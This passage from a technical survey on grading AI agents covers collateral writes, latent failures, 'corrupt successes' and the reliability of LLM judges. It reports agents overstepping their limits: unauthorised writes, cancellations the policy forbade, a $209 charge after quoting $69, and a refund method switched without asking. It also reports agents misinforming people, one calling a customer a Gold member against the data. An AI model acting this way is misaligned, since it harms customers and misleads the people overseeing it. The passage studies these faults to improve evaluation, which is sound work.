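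They took calls from the 800 reference solutions and from 4,388 logged conversations. They also called each function from up to 40 different states, stopping after 20 successful calls. A function counts as a write if any successful call changed the state, and otherwise as a read. A write is idempotent if repeating the same call changes nothing more. Cancelling an order is idempotent because a second attempt fails without changing the state, but adding 10 units to a tank is not.

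Whether a write is destructive is a matter of judgement. The researchers define a destructive write as one that nobody can undo or that affects a third party, for example by deleting data, sending a message, moving money or operating a car's brakes. The two researchers and two language models labelled the functions separately. They agreed fairly well on the writes (Fleiss' kappa of 0.75), but disagreed about, for instance, whether overwriting a file counts as deletion. The benchmark treats a write as destructive if any of the four labelled it so, and 24 of the 49 writes meet that standard.

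Comparing states reveals only the effects that the simulator models. In BFCL, contacting customer support changes no data, so the annotators had to recognise that the message would reach a person.

### Replaying the run

CAREFUL-Bench's scorer replays a saved conversation call by call, alongside the reference calls. A run succeeds "under effect safety" if it passes BFCL's checker and has neither of these faults:

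- **Collateral destructive call:** within a turn, the agent calls a destructive function more often than the reference does.
- **Duplicate write:** within a turn, the agent repeats a non-idempotent write with the same arguments after it has already succeeded, and the reference does not.

The scorer also counts redundant reads, failed calls and surplus steps, but these do not affect the verdict.

In run C, the agent calls `cancel_order` twice and the reference calls it once, so the run has one collateral call and fails. Run E has no collateral calls, because the rules don't cover what the agent tells the customer.

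These rules still depend on the reference plan and can reject a valid path. Suppose a user asks for a file to be moved and the reference plan uses the move command. An agent that copies the file and then deletes the original leaves the same files, but the rules count the deletion as a collateral change. Similarly, two calls of `fillTank(10)` correctly fill a 20-unit tank, but the rules would count the second call as a duplicate write.

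On BFCL's base category, the new score ranked 11 open models in nearly the same order as the official score (rank correlation ρ = 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). The gaps between models changed more. The leading open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, a loss of 29 of the 200 conversations, and its lead over Qwen3-8B shrank from 25 points to 16.

The ranking was stable only among the open models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell 2.5 points, from 71.5% to 69.0%, and overtook Llama-xLAM-2-8B. This result hardly depends on who labeled the destructive functions, since Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost between 14.0 and 14.5 points under every annotator's labels. It lost 22 points in the category where a necessary function is missing, and models there often used a destructive function instead.

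### When confirmation is missing

In BFCL's base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and the user confirmed none of these calls. An agent that asked for confirmation first would fail the turn because the scripted user never replies.

Kovalenko and Redchych therefore wrote a rule-based simulated user that can reply. It approves a proposed destructive action if the reference includes that action and refuses otherwise. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, mainly because the model got answers to its clarifying questions. It seldom asked for permission, and only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls came after the user said yes. Of the 712 conversations that need a destructive call, Haiku completed six with every such call confirmed, and no other model completed more than one that way.

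These numbers show that models rarely ask for permission, but not that they should have asked. A user who writes "delete this file" has arguably already given permission, and BFCL, unlike τ-bench, has no written policy that requires a second confirmation. A missing confirmation is a fault only if a rule requires one or the request leaves real doubt about what the user wants.

### Scoring permission separately from the goal

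*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task stores the goal conditions that the final data must meet and, separately, the writes that the user authorised. The collateral damage in a run is

CD = W ∖ (A ∪ I),

where W is the set of successful writes, A is the set that the request authorises, and I is a small set of bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. The symbol ∖ means "except those in". If CD contains anything, the run has a violation, whether or not it met the goal. A program makes both decisions from the recorded calls.

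In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models tested met the goal by sending the reply, but also made an unrequested write by commenting on a linked internal ticket. In the shop, A would contain only `cancel_order(17)`, so both writes to order 18 in run C would be collateral damage.

Across 2,211 runs, the models met the goal 89.2% of the time, and 12.8% of those successful runs contained an unauthorised write. Of these 252 runs, 192 came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which one, so the task has no goal conditions and every run meets the goal automatically. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

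A stricter state comparison would catch many of these violations. For example, the extra ticket comment stays in the data, so comparing the whole database would reveal it, while testing only the goal conditions would not.

Measuring permission separately also reveals large differences between models with similar success rates. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

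People do not always agree on what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. The overall rate of collateral damage also depends on how it is defined. It is 15.2% under the benchmark's own rules, but 7.6% if only writes visible outside the organisation count.

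An agent could avoid all collateral damage by asking about everything, so the researchers also measured unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of collateral damage, 5.5%, but it also had the highest rate of failing unambiguous tasks by asking instead of acting, 17.3%. In a separate test, the researchers told three models to ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing something the user had not named. Collateral damage fell by 52–71%, but goal completion also fell by 13–17 percentage points. No simulated user answers the questions, so goal completion might fall less in a real conversation.

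### Correct by luck

An agent can also skip a required check and reach the correct state by chance. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a latent failure. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The final state is correct if the customer told the truth, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

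The researchers' method uses guard functions, short programs that a language model writes from the airline's policy to check whether a write is allowed. It has three steps:

1. For each write in a finished run, a program executes the relevant guards.
2. When a guard looks something up, the program searches the agent's earlier calls for the same information.
3. If the agent never obtained that information but the final state is correct, the run has a latent failure.

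If the calls ro₁, …, ro_k can each supply a necessary fact, the search accepts any of them as the source, but at least one must come before the write. For example, an agent could get the cabin class from the details of one reservation or from a list of all the customer's reservations.

Six models each attempted the 50 airline tasks four times in a corrected version of τ²-bench. Latent failures, where a correct final state hides a violation, occurred in 4.0–8.5% of all runs, or 8.4–17.3% of the runs in which the agent changed any data. Some of the runs that changed data reached the wrong final state, so latent failures must make up a higher share of the successful ones.

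The measured rates of latent failure depend heavily on how completely the search program recognises equivalent sources. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found latent failures in 7% of them. A program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels in every case, and the main results use that model's code. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex missed so many valid sources that it produced rates of 17% and 20% for the two agents, and fewer than half of the failures it flagged were real.

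The step that agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status with a tool that the researchers had added to the benchmark. Part of the measured rate therefore reflects how agents behave with the extended set of tools, and may not apply to the original set.

### Checking what the agent did and said

A search through the calls cannot tell whether the agent misinformed the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, included the agent's statements when they evaluated three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four axes:

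- **Utility:** whether the run passes τ-bench's own check.
- **Efficiency:** how much time, text and tool use the run needs.
- **Interaction quality:** whether the agent respects the customer's wishes and answers their questions, among other things.
- **Procedural integrity:** whether the agent's actions follow the policy, and whether its statements match the policy, the data and its own actions.

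A run's gated score is

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆,

where U is 1 if the run passes τ-bench and 0 otherwise. The other factors are six yes-or-no checks, four for procedural integrity and two for interaction quality. Efficiency does not affect the gate. A run that passes τ-bench but fails any of the six checks is a "corrupt success".

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
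|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain, and pass^4 fell to 2–24%. Mistral did better than Kimi on retail tasks by τ-bench's score but worse once the six checks counted. None of the three models is current, so these rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

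GPT-5 was the LLM judge for all six checks, so it also graded its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Leaving out the other seven would lower the corrupt share of airline successes by only about two to four percentage points per model. However, the review covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

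Several of the confirmed cases are serious:

- Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's agreement and charged $209. The upgrade was the correct action, so the database matched.
- Kimi's customer chose to receive a refund on a travel certificate. When the tool rejected it, the agent used a gift card without asking.
- GPT-5 looked up a customer's profile and saw a regular membership. When it passed the case to a human colleague, it described the customer as a Gold member, as the customer had falsely claimed.

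Other faults are minor. One agent said the cheapest tickets could not be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. The gate gives that run the same zero as the run with the $209 charge, a limit that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The 27–78% figure is therefore the share of successes with any fault. The share that would harm a customer is smaller, but unknown.

The manual review also exposed faults in τ-bench itself. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel or change a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The run passed, but the database comparison would have failed it if the agent had made the booking, even though the task's written conditions only forbid cancelling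 or changing the old ticket.

### Results or process

People who favour outcome scoring point out that customers want a result, and that process rules, like a reference plan, can permit only one path. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to "avoid enforcing a rigid tool sequence" when an agent may find an unexpected but correct route. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a badly written rule that would have blocked a call made in 49 of 96 passing runs.

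The argument for process rules is that some steps are wrong whatever the result. The upgrade was the one the customer wanted, but they had agreed to pay $69, not $209. Google's advice also leaves room for such rules, since it includes checking whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely as well as successfully.

Latent failures should matter even to someone who cares only about results, because a benchmark is a small sample of the situations an agent will face. If the agent cancels tickets without checking dates, its success with honest customers is poor evidence of how it will do with dishonest ones.

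Some disputes over whether to score results or process are about what the policy means. Anthropic regards the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench as a better solution for the customer, although the benchmark failed the run. In a run reported in *Soteria* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a ticket to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. τ²-bench gave the run full credit, but *Soteria* calls the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Since the run's final database matched that of the benchmark's reference solution, that solution presumably made the same upgrade. Neither scoring results nor scoring process can settle whether the airline allows it, so someone has to write a clearer policy.

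### Which process rules leave other paths open

Process rules restrict an agent to a single path only if they specify the calls it must make. The table shows how different rules would work in the shop.

| Rule | Example | Effect on alternative paths |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden changes | Change no order except 17 | Any route that changes only order 17 passes |
| Information before a write | See order 17's price before cancelling it | `list_orders` and `read_order(17)` are both acceptable |
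| Consent before a write | Get a yes from the customer before cancelling | Any route passes if the agent asks first |
| True statements | Give the refund as €40 | No restriction on calls |
| A named call before a write | Call `read_order(17)` before cancelling | Run B fails, though its agent knew the price |
| A limit set by the reference | Make no destructive call beyond those in run A | A different set of writes with the same result can fail |
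| A fixed sequence | Make run A's three calls in order | Only one path passes |

The first four rules describe effects, knowledge, consent or claims, so they accept sequences of calls that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. The last three rules depend on particular calls, so each can reject a correct run.

The same requirement can be more or less restrictive depending on how it is written. *Soteria*'s monitor blocks a cancellation until the agent calls a specific tool to check whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. It would still block an agent that had learned this from another tool. Rabinovich and colleagues' method would accept the other tool if their program recognised it as equivalent.

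The policies in two of τ²-bench's three domains, airline and retail, seldom require a fixed sequence. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 67.4% of the airline policy's requirements and nearly all of the retail policy's concern procedure, but only 4.7% and 3.6%, respectively, prescribe an ordered workflow. A grader can therefore enforce most of these two policies without prescribing a path.

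In telecom support, by contrast, 54.0% of the requirements prescribe an order. The agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do, and then verify that it worked. If it gives the instruction before the diagnosis, the phone may still end up working, but the agent has broken the policy. A grader that enforces this order rejects only paths that the company would also reject.

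## How LLM judges score a run

A program can check whether an agent learned a price before it cancelled an order, but it has more trouble checking whether the customer really agreed to the cancellation or whether the agent's last message was true. A language model can read the conversation and answer such questions, and many benchmarks also use one to decide whether the whole run succeeded. How reliable that verdict is depends largely on what the judge reads and what it compares the run with.

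### What a judge receives and returns

An evaluator gives the LLM judge a prompt that contains the user's request and a record of what the agent did, which may be the final message, the list of tool calls, or the full trajectory with its tool results. The prompt may also include a reference answer or plan, the company's policy, and a rubric (a written list of criteria). The judge replies with a pass or fail, a label, a score or, if it reads two runs, a choice between them. Evaluators usually ask for a fixed format so that a program can read the verdict.

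A judge with a reference compares the agent's work with a known correct answer or plan. In the shop, the reference might say that order 17 is cancelled and the refund is €40. A judge with a rubric checks criteria such as "the agent changed no other order" and "the agent stated the correct refund", which don't prescribe the steps the agent takes. A judge with neither has to work out what a correct result would be. Many benchmarks supply both a reference and a rubric.

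A judge's verdicts on the same run can vary, so evaluators often ask for several. If the judge passes a run three times and fails it twice, a majority vote scores the run as a full success, while an average gives it 0.6. Voting removes some random errors. If each verdict independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 6% of the time. But voting does not remove an error that all five verdicts share, for example because the prompt leaves out the price of order 17.

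### The case for a judge

The argument for judges is that tasks have many valid solutions, no practical rule lists them all, and a capable model recognises a valid one. If all three claims are true, a judge will wrongly reject fewer runs than a comparison with one stored plan.

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) relies on the first premise. It uses a judge because an agent may choose an equivalent tool or a different valid order, and exact matching would understate the agent's success in those cases. Run B is a small example of the same problem.

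The second premise is false for pure lookup tasks, such as those in PlanBench-XL, and comparing final data doesn't require a list of paths. A judge is most useful when the result is free text or when nobody has built a simulator.

The third premise needs evidence, and it covers only half of a judge's work, since a judge must also reject failures.

### What a final message can show

Some judges read the agent's final answer but not its tool calls. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) tests agents on 600 requests with 188 tools from 33 servers. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the request, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, and returns pass or fail. It is instructed to put the user's main intent first, ignore formatting and wordiness, and treat specific outside data in the answer as conclusive evidence that the agent used a tool.

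That last instruction would mislead the judge in the shop. Runs B and D end with the same message, and the judge would count the refund figure in it as evidence of tool use in both, although the agent in run D never cancelled anything. The table shows what a careful judge could decide as it receives more of the record.

| What the judge reads besides the request | Run B | Run D | Run E |
|---|---|---|---|
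| Final message | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell |
| Final message and reference answer (€40) | looks correct | looks correct | wrong figure |
| Final message and tool calls | probably correct | no cancellation | cannot tell |
| Final message, tool calls and tool results | correct | no cancellation | wrong figure |

A judge can see the problem in run D from the list of calls alone, because the list contains no call to `cancel_order`. For run E it also needs the results, because the calls are correct and the price appears only in what they returned. It needs the results for run B too, to see that the cancellation went through and that `list_orders` had already shown the price.

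Guo and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by keeping only servers that store nothing from one request to the next. Most of the work is therefore finding information, and a wrong answer is usually visible in the text. The same judge would be a poor choice for scoring tasks in a shop, where the agent's main job is to change the data.

To check the judge, three experts each graded the same 60 answers, ten from each of the benchmark's six task categories. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 55 of them (91.67%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.734. Agreement among the experts, measured with the related Fleiss' kappa, was slightly lower at 0.671. The judge's agreement is good, but with 60 answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. All the answers also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this check would not reveal whether the judge is more lenient towards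 the style of some of the ten models the benchmark ranks.

### Lenient and strict judging

Two judges can read the same trajectory and disagree because their instructions set different standards. The *CIPO* study has one of the more lenient protocols. It compares ways of training small models to choose between single tools and "skills", which are packaged sequences of calls. The judge, Qwen3.5-plus, receives the task, a reference sequence of calls, the agent's own calls with their results, and the final answer. It gives a score from 0 to 10, and the score determines the label:

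- **Yes:** 7 or more
- **Partial:** at least 4 but less than 7
- **No:** less than 4

The judge scores each of 100 runs five times. Li and colleagues count both "yes" and "partial" as success, calculate the success rate for each round of judging, and average the five rates.

The instructions make it fairly easy to pass. A run that makes a few relevant calls but misses core steps scores 3 or 4, and a 4 counts as a success. Run D fits that description because the agent makes one relevant call and misses the cancellation. The judge also evaluates the agent's strategy and overlooks tool errors if the calls were reasonable. If `cancel_order(17)` returned an error and the agent told the customer the order was cancelled, the run might still pass.

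Li and colleagues ran two stricter checks. In one, GPT-4o judged the runs without knowing which training method had produced them, and only a "yes" counted as a success. In the other, the programs that come with Toolathlon, one of the study's three benchmarks, tested whether the final state met each task's requirements.

| Training method | Yes or partial | Yes only, GPT-4o | Toolathlon's programs |
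|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 22.9% | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, single tools only | 26.7% | 19.6% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with skills | 29.3% | 21.4% | 17.7% |
| CIPO | 36.5% | 27.7% | 25.2% |

The two columns of judge scores are averages over all three benchmarks, while the programs cover only Toolathlon. The four methods rank in the same order under all three checks, which supports the claim that CIPO trains better agents. But the success rates depend heavily on the grader. On Toolathlon alone, CIPO scored 35.7% under the lenient judge, about ten points higher than under the programs. This comparison is approximate because the programs' figure is an average over three training runs.

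Judging five times also reveals little about how precise these rates are, because the judge reread the same 100 runs each time. For a single model and benchmark, the success rate varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about two points. But with a success rate near 35%, a different sample of 100 tasks would typically move the result by almost five points.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, take the opposite approach and tell their judge to be harsh. Their benchmark scores plans without running them. In its step-by-step tasks, a model reads a recorded trajectory up to some point and predicts the next one to three actions. The judge receives the request, the trajectory so far, the available tools, the recorded next step and the model's prediction. It then answers yes or no for six kinds of error:

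1. The step misreads the goal.
2. It ends the task too early.
3. It breaks a stated constraint.
4. Its logic fails, for example because it needs a result that the agent doesn't have yet.
5. It misuses a tool.
6. It invents a tool or a fact.

The judge also grades the step from 0 to 1 in intervals of 0.2. A step with one trivial flaw gets 0.8 but still counts as incorrect, because any error means a fail. The judge must treat even a potential error as an error. When the model writes a complete plan in advance, the judge instead assesses whether the plan would solve the task, and the second error becomes leaving out part of the request.

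In the shop, step-by-step judging would catch faults that don't show in the final data. The judge should mark the cancellation of order 18 in run C as a misread goal, even though the agent repairs it later. In run D, the agent ends the task too early, and in run E it states a refund that contradicts the tool results. Run B tests whether the judge accepts a valid step that differs from the reference. After `list_orders`, the next step in the reference is `read_order(17)`, but the agent cancels the order straight away. The judge should accept this because the agent already knows the price. However, its instructions tell it both to accept valid alternatives and to mark any doubtful step as an error, and a judge might follow either.

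### Whether judges recognise a correct plan

Sun and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 720 plans and predicted steps. People labeled 413 correct and 307 incorrect. The paper reports each judge's accuracy in percentages, so readers can calculate how many errors of each kind the judge made.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Incorrect plans passed (of 307) | Correct plans failed (of 413) |
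|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 44 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.6% | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 28 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 114 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro without the reference | 80.8% | 96 | 42 |

Without the reference answer, Gemini 3 Pro passed more than twice as many incorrect plans and failed more than three times as many correct ones. So part of a judge's apparent ability to recognise good work comes from comparing that work with a reference.

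A judge given a reference solution can still accept other solutions. Sun and colleagues separately examined 54 correct plans that differed from the reference, and Gemini 3 Pro judged 50 of them correctly (93%), compared with 209 of the 213 plans that followed the reference (98%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 51 of the 54 alternatives, but it also passed more than a third of incorrect plans. Accepting alternatives is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the judge also rejects incorrect plans.

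These results support the third premise for judges that have a sound reference. All the judges are older models, and current ones may do better. The researchers supplied the human labels themselves, and nobody executed the plans, so both the researchers and the judges were predicting what would work.

Models find it harder to choose between two similar runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, but one is better. The pairs cover complex planning, recovery from errors, refusal of harmful requests, and tasks that the available tools can't help with. Language models judged each pair once in each order, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Guessing would score 50%.

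The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%. GPT-5 averaged 68.54%. It chose the better run in 84.8% of the pairs about refusing harmful requests, but in only 45.8% of the hardest planning pairs with several user turns. There were just 73 of those planning pairs, so the 45.8% is indistinguishable from guessing.

Wang and colleagues also describe recurring mistakes by LLM judges. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly, and such a judge might rank run A above run B. Some judges rewarded an agent for repeating a failed call unchanged. Others preferred an agent that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request.

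The 70% figure comes from a test that deliberately used bad runs resembling good ones, some made by slightly editing a good run, so it doesn't mean that judges get 30% of ordinary runs wrong. The median scores from a panel of three language models determined the correct choices. People audited 291 pairs, but the reported kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 measure how well two annotators agreed with each other, not with the panel.

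### When judges follow the reference

A judge that relies on a reference will inherit any mistakes in it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Judges Follow the Reference* by asking models to judge one argument of a tool call at a time, such as the vehicle ID in a car rental. The judge reads part of the conversation, the tool's description and the proposed value, then scores how likely the value is to be correct.

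The study mostly reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct value a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. If a judge scores two correct values 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong values 0.6 and 0.1, the correct value scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A perfect judge gets 100% and a guessing judge 50%. AUROC measures how well a judge ranks values, but someone who needs a pass or fail must still choose a cut-off score.

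In the main experiment on hidden information, the user's request identifies an item indirectly, and an earlier tool result lists eight items. The experiment has two versions, which differ only in whether the correct item comes second or last. The judge sees only the first 1,000 characters of the result, so it can read the second item but not the last.

Four judges had AUROCs between 92% and almost 100% when they could see the correct item, and between 40% and 49% when it was cut off. The range was 27–40% when Ma and colleagues compared the correct value only with a wrong one that the judge could still see. A judge that merely lacked information should have had an AUROC near 50%, but these judges tended to prefer the wrong value because they could see it.

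Judges can also reject correct arguments when no text is missing. Some arguments have a default value in the tool's description, which applies if the user doesn't specify one. On one benchmark, the judges could read every default and no text was cut, yet they accepted correct defaults less often than correct values that appeared in the request. When Ma and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments, the gap ranged from 14 to 51 percentage points across seven judges.

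The researchers also wrote references that stated the right value and where it came from, then replaced that value with a wrong one. On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 points for correct arguments and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones. The judges had gotten many of these verdicts right before seeing any reference. On a third benchmark, where a program had generated the wrong values, judges accepted them less often.

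Stored reference answers are sometimes wrong, as in τ²-bench and DynamicMCPBench. A judge may accept more varied wording than a text search does and still reject a correct answer because the stored one is wrong.

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy in which a separate model writes the reference. This model receives the complete history but not the value the agent proposed, and outputs the expected value and its source. The judge then receives this reference along with its usual shortened input. The method improved AUROC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1 to 22 points. For Qwen3.8-27B on a benchmark with long tool results, AUROC rose from 79% to 95%, compared with 85% when the judge read the full history itself.

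Hiding the agent's value from the model that writes the reference is important, because that model endorsed wrong values up to six times as often when it could see them. But as with any single reference, if two values are acceptable and the model names only one, the judge may reject the other.

The study covers individual arguments, so its figures are not error rates for verdicts on whole runs. Its judges were specialised scoring models and open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested larger judges, which accepted most plans that differed from a reference. This suggests that stronger models follow references less blindly, but the references in that test were sound. Neither study shows how a leading model judges a whole run against a wrong reference.

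### Shortened inputs

Evaluators often shorten what a judge reads because long trajectories are expensive and may not fit in the prompt. *CIPO* keeps only the first 500 characters of each tool result and of the agent's final answer.

Shortening tool results can penalise one valid path but not another. Suppose the shop had 200 orders, and order 17 came late in the list. In run A, the price would still appear in the short result of `read_order(17)`. In run B, the agent read the price in the full list, but the judge would see only the beginning of that list. The €40 figure would look invented, so the judge might fail run B even though the agent did nothing wrong.

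In experiments by Ma and colleagues, giving the judge the full history raised AUROC by 11 to 26 points for values whose source had been cut. It did not help with values that matched no text in the history, such as those an agent has to infer, and it made one judge considerably worse on them. Very long inputs can also be a problem, since several judges in Plan-RewardBench scored below 50% once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A judge that compares two runs reaches that length sooner because it reads both.

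Another remedy is to show the judge only relevant excerpts, but how they are chosen can bias the verdict. Ma and colleagues tried using the text around each appearance of the proposed value in the history. Such excerpts always contain the value, even when it is wrong. Of 59 wrong values, three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two. In the shop, it would be safer to select the rows for every order that the agent read individually or changed, plus the order named in the request. That rule doesn't depend on what the agent claimed, and it would keep the rows for order 18 in run C.

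### Changes to the rubric or the judge

If a language model writes a new rubric for each evaluation run, the standard can change while the agent stays the same. One rubric for the shop might require the agent to cancel the right order and state the refund. Another might also require it to open the order before cancelling it. Run B would pass under the first rubric and fail under the second.

Evaluators can write the rubric once, have a person check it and store it with the task, so that scores are comparable over time. Any mistake in the rubric then affects every score until someone notices and corrects it. After a correction, evaluators have to rescore the old runs before comparing them with new ones.

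Replacing the judge can have a similar effect. On the 720 plans that Sun and colleagues labelled, people passed 57%, while the LLM judges passed 54% (GPT-5), 62% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). An evaluator who switched from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would see the pass rate rise by 14 points even though the plans were the same. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the evaluator may not know that the judge has changed.

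As a precaution, evaluators usually fix the exact version of the judge and save the trajectories so that a new judge can score the old runs. Sun and colleagues recommend Qwen3.5-397B because evaluators can run it on their own computers and keep the same version. It agreed with people almost as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it marked 33 correct plans as failures, compared with 12 for Gemini, and it needs a lot of hardware. Evaluators also need to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on recent runs, because a fixed version keeps its faults and agents may start to produce longer runs or different kinds of mistakes than those on which people first checked it.

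## Graders compared with human reviewers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared fixed programs and LLM judges with human reviewers, and their results seem to conflict. In customer-service tasks, a program that compared final data agreed with human reviewers far more often than an LLM judge did. In web tasks, fixed rules rejected almost half of the runs that reviewers considered successful, while LLM judges rejected far fewer.

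### A program and a judge on the same runs

Im ran agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, 24 times each, for 2,160 runs in total. The agents used GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The benchmark scored each run by comparing its final database and actions with the gold annotation. GPT-4.1 mini also judged every run twice, and a run passed if either verdict was a pass. The judge read the customer's situation, the messages, the tool calls and the first 600 characters of each tool result, but not the gold annotation or the company's policy.

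The judge's two verdicts matched in 98.2% of runs. Its final verdict matched the benchmark's in only 56.2%, and nearly all the disagreements went the same way:

| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed the run | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark failed the run | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 95.6% of the runs. If it had passed every run, it would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, only three points less often than it did. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.07, barely above chance. The high pass rate also makes the 98.2% less impressive, because two independent verdicts, each with a 95.6% chance of being a pass, would match about 92% of the time.

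### What the reviewers decided

These counts do not show which grader was right, so Im and a colleague each labeled 120 of the runs. They did not see the graders' verdicts or the gold annotation. For each run, they answered three questions:

- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse one that the rules forbid?
- **Policy:** did the agent comply with the company's policy, judging by how things stood at the end?
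- **Write decision:** did the agent change the data when it should have, and otherwise leave them alone?

Im weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160. The table gives each grader's agreement with the reviewers' final answers. The last two columns show errors on the task question as a share of all runs.

| Grader | Task | Policy | Write decision | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
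| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The reviewers passed 56.8% of runs on the task question. A grader's own pass rate is that figure plus its false passes minus its false fails:

judge: 0.568 + 0.399 − 0.018 ≈ 0.95

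benchmark: 0.568 + 0.070 − 0.112 ≈ 0.53

A company that relied on this judge would therefore report a 95% success rate for agents that succeeded 57% of the time. Both estimates are close to the pass rates over all 2,160 runs, 95.6% and 53.4%, so the weighted sample seems to represent the whole set well.

The judge passed 92% of the runs that the reviewers failed (0.399 / 0.432). The benchmark passed 16% of the runs that the reviewers failed and failed 20% of those they passed. These two kinds of error partly offset each other, which helped bring the benchmark's overall success rate close to the reviewers', so its average is more reliable than its verdict on a single run.

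The human labels also vary in quality. On the task question, the two reviewers agreed on 84.2% of runs before any discussion, about as often as the benchmark's scoring matched their final answers. On the policy question, they agreed on 65.0% of runs. After they met to clarify the criterion and labeled the runs again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31. No grader did better on the policy question than a grader that passed every run would have, so the policy column cannot be used to rank the graders.

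The labels are less independent than outsiders' labels would be, because Im designed the study and was one of the two reviewers, and the other worked at the same company. The reviewers settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. When Im excluded the labels settled this way, the benchmark's scoring still agreed with the reviewers far more often than the judge did on the task and the write decision.

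### Forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed data in a task that called for no change, and the reviewers considered this a mistake. In one run, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

The judge passed all 11 of these runs, with or without the policy in its prompt. When Im gave it the complete tool results, it passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. The missing policy and the shortened text therefore explain little of this model's failure to detect forbidden writes.

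Im also scored the runs with a program whose only gold information is whether each task calls for a write. A run passes if it contains a write exactly when the task calls for one. In the shop, cancelling order 17 calls for a write, so runs A, B, C and E pass and run D fails. An agent that cancelled only order 18 would also pass, because the program ignores which order the agent changed. If the customer asked to cancel order 19, which has already shipped, any run with a successful cancellation would fail.

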